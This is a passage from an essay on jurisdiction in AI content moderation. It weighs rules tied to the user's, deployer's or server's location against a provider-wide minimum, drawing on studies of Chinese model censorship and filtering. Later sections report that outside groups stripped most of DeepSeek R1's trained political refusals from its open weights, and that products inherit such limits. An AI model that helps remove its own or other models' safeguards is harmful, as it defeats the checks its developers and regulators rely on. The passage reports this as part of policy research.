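- Computer's place: the check applies the standard of the country where the machine running the model stands.
- Provider's minimum: the check applies one standard everywhere, and the provider writes it.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on making AI systems follow the law. It lists several options for whose local law a system should follow, including that of the user, the deployer, the developer, the place where the computer is, and other people the system affects. It leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

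### The user's place

There are two good reasons to apply the moderation standard of the country the user is in. In a democracy, a country's voters can change its laws, and the harm from fraud or incitement often falls on people near the user. Most legislators who have dealt with chatbots take this view, including those in the EU, Britain and Australia. California's AI laws also apply based on the user's location, wherever the company is registered, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

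The practical objection is that somebody has to locate the user. Websites do this fairly well. EU law generally requires sites to ask visitors for consent to cookies, and *RegTrack* (2026) found that 61–64% of sites hosted in the United States showed a consent banner to visitors from the EU, while visitors from most other places rarely saw one. A model provider that sees only its customer's server would have to rely on the French firm to report each user's country. A country code reveals little by itself, so the difficulty is mostly whether the provider can trust the firm's report.

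The stronger objection is that some local laws are unjust. A provider that followed the rule strictly would apply Russia's ban on the "LGBT movement" to a teenager in Moscow who asked for advice about coming out. Kolt and colleagues base their case for using law on the legitimacy of democratic lawmaking, so under their argument a provider has little reason to enforce that ban except fear of punishment.

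### The deployer's place

A deployer has an address, a contract with the provider and some knowledge of what its product is for. The provider can check the address once, when the deployer opens an account, and doesn't need to know anything about the users. The closest legal model for standards that follow the deployer is the EU's country-of-origin principle.

That principle works tolerably well in the EU because its member countries share a great deal of law and can act together against abuse. Applied worldwide, it would encourage firms to base themselves in lenient countries. A company selling a tool that undresses people in photographs could register in a country that had not banned it and serve Australians from there.

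The rule can also spread strict standards to other countries. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of consumer contracts, found that DeepSeek applied only the law of its home country, China, wherever the consumer was, while the other services accepted the consumer's local law. Contract terms mainly govern disputes between the company and its customer, so this is weak evidence about what each service blocks, but DeepSeek's filters also apply Chinese standards to users abroad.

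### The computer's place

The computer is the only part of the arrangement that a state can physically seize. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins explain in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that this attracts governments because countries with neither the big AI developers nor a market those developers care about could still impose rules on data centres on their soil, for instance by requiring legal checks when a model or its data arrives. Orders about computers abroad are harder to enforce, and other states may contest them.

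The proposals under discussion mostly concern security standards, government records and tracking powerful systems. It is hard to find anyone who argues that the computer's location should set the rules for speech. Under cross-region routing, the standard would then change with the load, so a user could get an answer to a question and be refused the same answer a few hours later.

If moderation standards followed the computer, most countries would also have no say in them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) of six large providers in October 2023. Only 30 countries had a region with GPUs, and the United States and China had 49 of the 101 such regions. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a later count of 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries. The two counts may not cover exactly the same chips, but most of the added regions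 seem to be in countries that already had one.

Even for those 33 countries, the computer's location may matter less than it seems to. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes a data centre's location from the nationality of its owner and of its chip supplier. An American-owned data centre in Sydney with Nvidia chips is Australian only by location.

### An older argument about stored data

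Legal scholars had a similar dispute about emails and files a decade ago. Daskal (2015), in *The Un-Territoriality of Data*, argued that the location of data is a poor basis for rights and duties. Territorial rules need a clear difference between "here" and "there", and a reason why that difference matters. But data move easily, can be split between countries, mix with other people's data and are usually held by a company that decides where they go. Daskal also warned against letting each country demand data from anywhere without regard to other countries' interests.

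In *Against Data Exceptionalism*, Woods replied that this was less new than it looked, because courts have long assigned locations to intangible things such as debts and company shares. The history of debts supports both sides. In 1905 the US Supreme Court held that a debt travelled with the debtor, so a Maryland creditor could seize a debt owed by a North Carolina man while he was visiting Baltimore. But the Court abandoned most of this approach in 1977, because the property's location often had little to do with the dispute.

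Svantesson, in *Against 'Against Data Exceptionalism'*, accused Woods of conflating different questions about jurisdiction. Separating them is very useful for moderation. The computer's location matters a good deal to whether a state can enforce a rule, since its police can enter the building, but it is a much weaker reason for that state to write the rule. Svantesson has proposed elsewhere that a state should act only if it has a substantial connection to the matter and a legitimate interest in it, and if acting is reasonable given everyone else's interests. Australia would not have a substantial connection to a prompt from France that was processed in Sydney for one second.

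A prompt sent abroad for a safety check illustrates Daskal's point about the arbitrary location of data better than an email does. A company may keep an email in Dublin for years, and it may have chosen Dublin because the customer lives nearby. It sends the prompt to Sydney because chips are available there. Woods is still right that territory matters, since users and companies have physical locations too.

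### The provider's minimum

With a single worldwide standard, the provider does not have to locate anyone and, as with reports to the police, can more easily refuse a government's special requests. Companies can defend such a standard by pointing to how much they already agree on. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) call refusals shared by the main models "global censorship" and refusals specific to one developer "local censorship". The shared refusals cover instructions for making weapons, cyberattacks, methods of self-harm, sexual material about children and incitement to imminent violence.

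Moderation standards in different countries can overlap more than they first appear to. Naseh and colleagues gave o3-mini-high, an American model from OpenAI, an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive in China, and it refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful by ordinary standards, such as help with an attack, and only happened to mention China.

However, Naseh and colleagues used three models, two from OpenAI and one from Meta, to decide what counted as globally harmful, so the "global" category was based on the outputs of American companies' models. This probably doesn't matter for bomb recipes, but it shows how easily a worldwide minimum can become one country's view of what any decent person would refuse.

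Daskal made a related objection in *Borders and Bits* (2018), arguing that powerful states and multinational companies were both making rules on their own, and that the companies increasingly decided whose rules governed speech and privacy almost everywhere. People in Lyon or Osaka have not voted on a minimum standard written in San Francisco, and they have few ways to change it.

### The same four cases

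The rules disagree most clearly on particular requests:

- A French tourist in Bangkok asks a French firm's chatbot for a satirical poem about the Thai king. Thai law punishes insulting the king with three to 15 years in prison. The model is running in Frankfurt.
- A German firm sells a writing assistant in Japan, and a user in Osaka asks it for the leaflet denying the Holocaust. Japan has no law against Holocaust denial. The model is running in Tokyo.
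- A teenager in Lyon asks a French chatbot about self-harm at a busy hour, and the request overflows to Sydney. Australian codes require some chatbots to keep self-harm content away from children.
- A student in Lyon downloads R1, a DeepSeek model whose weights anybody can copy, runs it on a computer at home and asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

| Case | User's place | Deployer's place | Computer's place | Provider's minimum |
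|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist in Bangkok | Refuse | Write the poem | Write it from Frankfurt | Write it, with most Western providers |
| German firm, user in Osaka | Write the leaflet | Refuse | Write it from Tokyo, refuse from Frankfurt | Depends on the provider |
| Lyon request sent to Sydney | French rules | French rules | Australian codes, at busy hours only | Same answer at all hours |
| R1 on a student's computer | French law allows an answer, but nobody else runs a check | Same, since the student is also the deployer | Same | DeepSeek's trained refusal, unless somebody has removed it |

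The tourist's case is awkward for the user's-place rule because the same person would get the poem a week later at home. The software might also get the location wrong. A phone on a French contract abroad often connects through the French operator, so the tourist's internet address may look French.

The provider could instead use the country where the person opened the account. In 2016, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that the Chinese messaging app WeChat censored accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers, even when those users were abroad. Using the account's country gives a French tourist the freer answer and a Chinese student in Toronto the stricter one.

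In the Osaka case, the rule that follows the deployer's location gives Japanese users a limit that neither they nor their parliament chose. If a German firm wanted that limit anyway, out of conviction or concern about its own liability, the other rules would let it add one.

In the last row, where the student already has the model, the French standard applies under three of the rules. Nothing enforces it, because there is no provider between the student and the model, and no classifier unless the student installs one. Only the behaviour that the developer trained into the model remains. The student in Lyon could therefore get a Chinese standard at home, even though the French one applies under every legal rule.

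### Which layers can differ from place to place

A provider can train a standard into a model's weights, write it into instructions that the model receives before each conversation, or enforce it with separate filters on prompts and answers. Kolt and colleagues note that changing the instructions or filters can cost much less than retraining, and that some interventions are better suited than others to a newly passed or repealed law. A provider can load different filters for different customers, but it would need a separate version of the model for each country to vary the weights by country.

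The best measurements come from Chinese models, because China's political rules differ so much from other countries' that their effects are easy to spot. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%.

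All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese models and other models. Pan and Xu caution that they cannot show that regulation caused the difference between models. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate dates from before China's generative AI measures took effect, which suggests regulation may have played a role, but this is only one model.

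In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove and colleagues studied the filters outside the models. In March 2025, they sent 80 sensitive questions in English and in both Chinese scripts to five Chinese services and recorded the traffic between the service and the browser. Sometimes the service sent nearly the whole answer before the browser replaced it with an error message. Qwen, for example, answered "Who is the leader of China?" correctly and then withdrew the answer with a content warning. The model had evidently not refused, so a separate filter must have removed the answer.

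DeepSeek's service blocked 28 of the 80 questions at least once in English, and 30 in Chinese. The open-weight versions lack these filters, so somebody who downloads the model gets only the restrictions trained into it. When R1 came out, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's hosted service generated several paragraphs about the treatment of the Uyghurs and then deleted them, while smaller versions running on a user's own computer censored much less consistently.

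Those smaller versions are different models, though, and R1 itself keeps many of its refusals when it runs privately. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 refused or answered with a stock pro-government text, after removing prompts that the three American models classified as harmful. For these prompts, R1 usually skipped the visible reasoning it writes before other answers. Because they collected only prompts that R1 censored, the count doesn't measure how often R1 would refuse an ordinary user.

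These filters apparently did not vary by country. Ablove and colleagues repeated the test from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same kinds of blocking in all three. Four of the five services blocked the same questions at the input stage in each place. All three places are outside mainland China, so the services might still have treated mainland users differently. But people in Taiwan got a filter that their law did not require.

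The filters varied by language. At the input stage, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao blocked the same questions in the simplified characters used on the mainland and the traditional ones used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, but a largely different set in English. Trained behaviour can also vary by language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) found that this Chinese open-weight model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

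Language is a bad substitute for location in setting moderation standards, because a Chinese speaker in Toronto gets the stricter treatment and an English speaker in Shanghai may get the looser one. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) describes how this can happen without any filter, because a model trained on censored text may be less likely to express the views that censors removed. American models are probably exposed to the same influence. Fortune (2026) reported evidence that Chinese propaganda reaches their training data, though none of it showed that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American companies.

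Foreign companies can also pass a Chinese standard on to their customers without knowing it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3 Max returned errors for sensitive prompts sent through an American reseller, which suggests that a filter on Alibaba's servers blocked them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with downloaded models, which it calls "censorship leakage". A product built on DeepSeek's weights can inherit the model's limits even if the product's users have never heard of DeepSeek.

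Whether those limits last depends on what people do with the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that independent groups have removed most of R1's political refusals while largely preserving its test scores. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes research by the American company CTGT, which found that a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs did not always keep the restrictions. CTGT customises models for companies, so it has some interest in that finding.

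Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily remove the political views in its answers. When the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, asked an "uncensored" R1 about Taiwan, the output still described the island as part of China "since ancient times". So under a rule that follows the user or the deployer, a provider can switch off a filter for France much more reliably than it can give French users a model without Chinese (or American) assumptions.

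### Combining the rules

The main reason to combine the rules is that no single one handles all four cases well. One combination would have three layers. A common minimum standard would apply to everyone for grave harms, such as sexual abuse of children and help with mass-casualty weapons. The user's law would apply to speech. The deployer would then choose settings for its own product. It could make any rule stricter or loosen the provider's ordinary defaults, for instance so that a clinic can ask about toxic doses, but it could not go below the minimum standard or the user's law.

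Kolt and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow the law, which they call a "lower bound" that leaves room for other standards. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank instructions in a "chain of command", so a business customer can change some of a model's behaviour but not all of it. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI offer products for national control over AI, including localised models.

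The user's country is missing, and would have to be sent with each request so that a computer in Sydney could load the French speech rules for a prompt from Lyon. A classifier that takes a written policy could switch between countries' rules without retraining, although nobody seems to have measured how well such a classifier applies different countries' speech laws. Kolt and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether AI systems can work out which jurisdiction applies. The compliance tests they cite cover particular laws, such as the GDPR and the EU AI Act.

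In the Osaka case, the layered standard would let the assistant write the leaflet unless the German firm had turned that off. The teenager in Lyon would get the same answer at any hour. Both results seem better than those of a rule based on the computer's location. The assistant would still refuse the tourist in Bangkok the poem.

A provider could soften that last result by applying a country's speech law only where it has a legal duty to, and by telling the user which law is behind the refusal. A French firm with no business in Thailand probably has little to fear from a Thai court, and could write the poem. A provider with an office in Bangkok has staff whom the police can arrest. The same tourist could therefore get different answers from the two companies, which is untidy but follows from the risks each company faces.

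The layers have almost no effect on a downloaded model except through training, and the timing of safeguards matters. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) analyses when German criminal law could hold a provider responsible for abuse images that a user makes. It concludes that up-to-date safeguards must be in place when the user gets technical access to the model. The provider of a hosted model can keep improving its safeguards and is judged again at each request, whereas for a downloaded model the relevant moment is the download. Developers who take the common floor seriously should therefore train it into the weights before release, even though some people will remove it.

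One objection to a minimum standard for all countries is that its limits are disputed even for the gravest harms. Japan's 2014 ban on possessing child abuse images left out manga and animation, while German law also forbids distributing drawn images. Most large models refuse requests for such drawings everywhere. Many people would welcome this, but it makes the providers' minimum stricter than the law of Japan, a democracy with 120 million people, and therefore stricter than a standard covering only what every democracy forbids.

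Somebody also has to decide which requests are "speech" and which are grave harms, and governments can gain a lot from how a topic is classified. A state that calls criticism of its army terrorism would want providers to treat that criticism as a grave harm. It would help to keep the list of grave harms short, publish it, and include only conduct that independent courts in many countries already punish. But companies would still apply the list, so Daskal's objection about private control would remain.

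The scheme also doesn't account for people who are neither users nor deployers. The user in Ohio who wants a leaflet for Munich is subject to American law under the layer based on the user's location, although the leaflet's readers would be in Germany. Kolt and colleagues list the location of the people affected as one option, but adding it would cover this request only if the prompt mentioned Munich.
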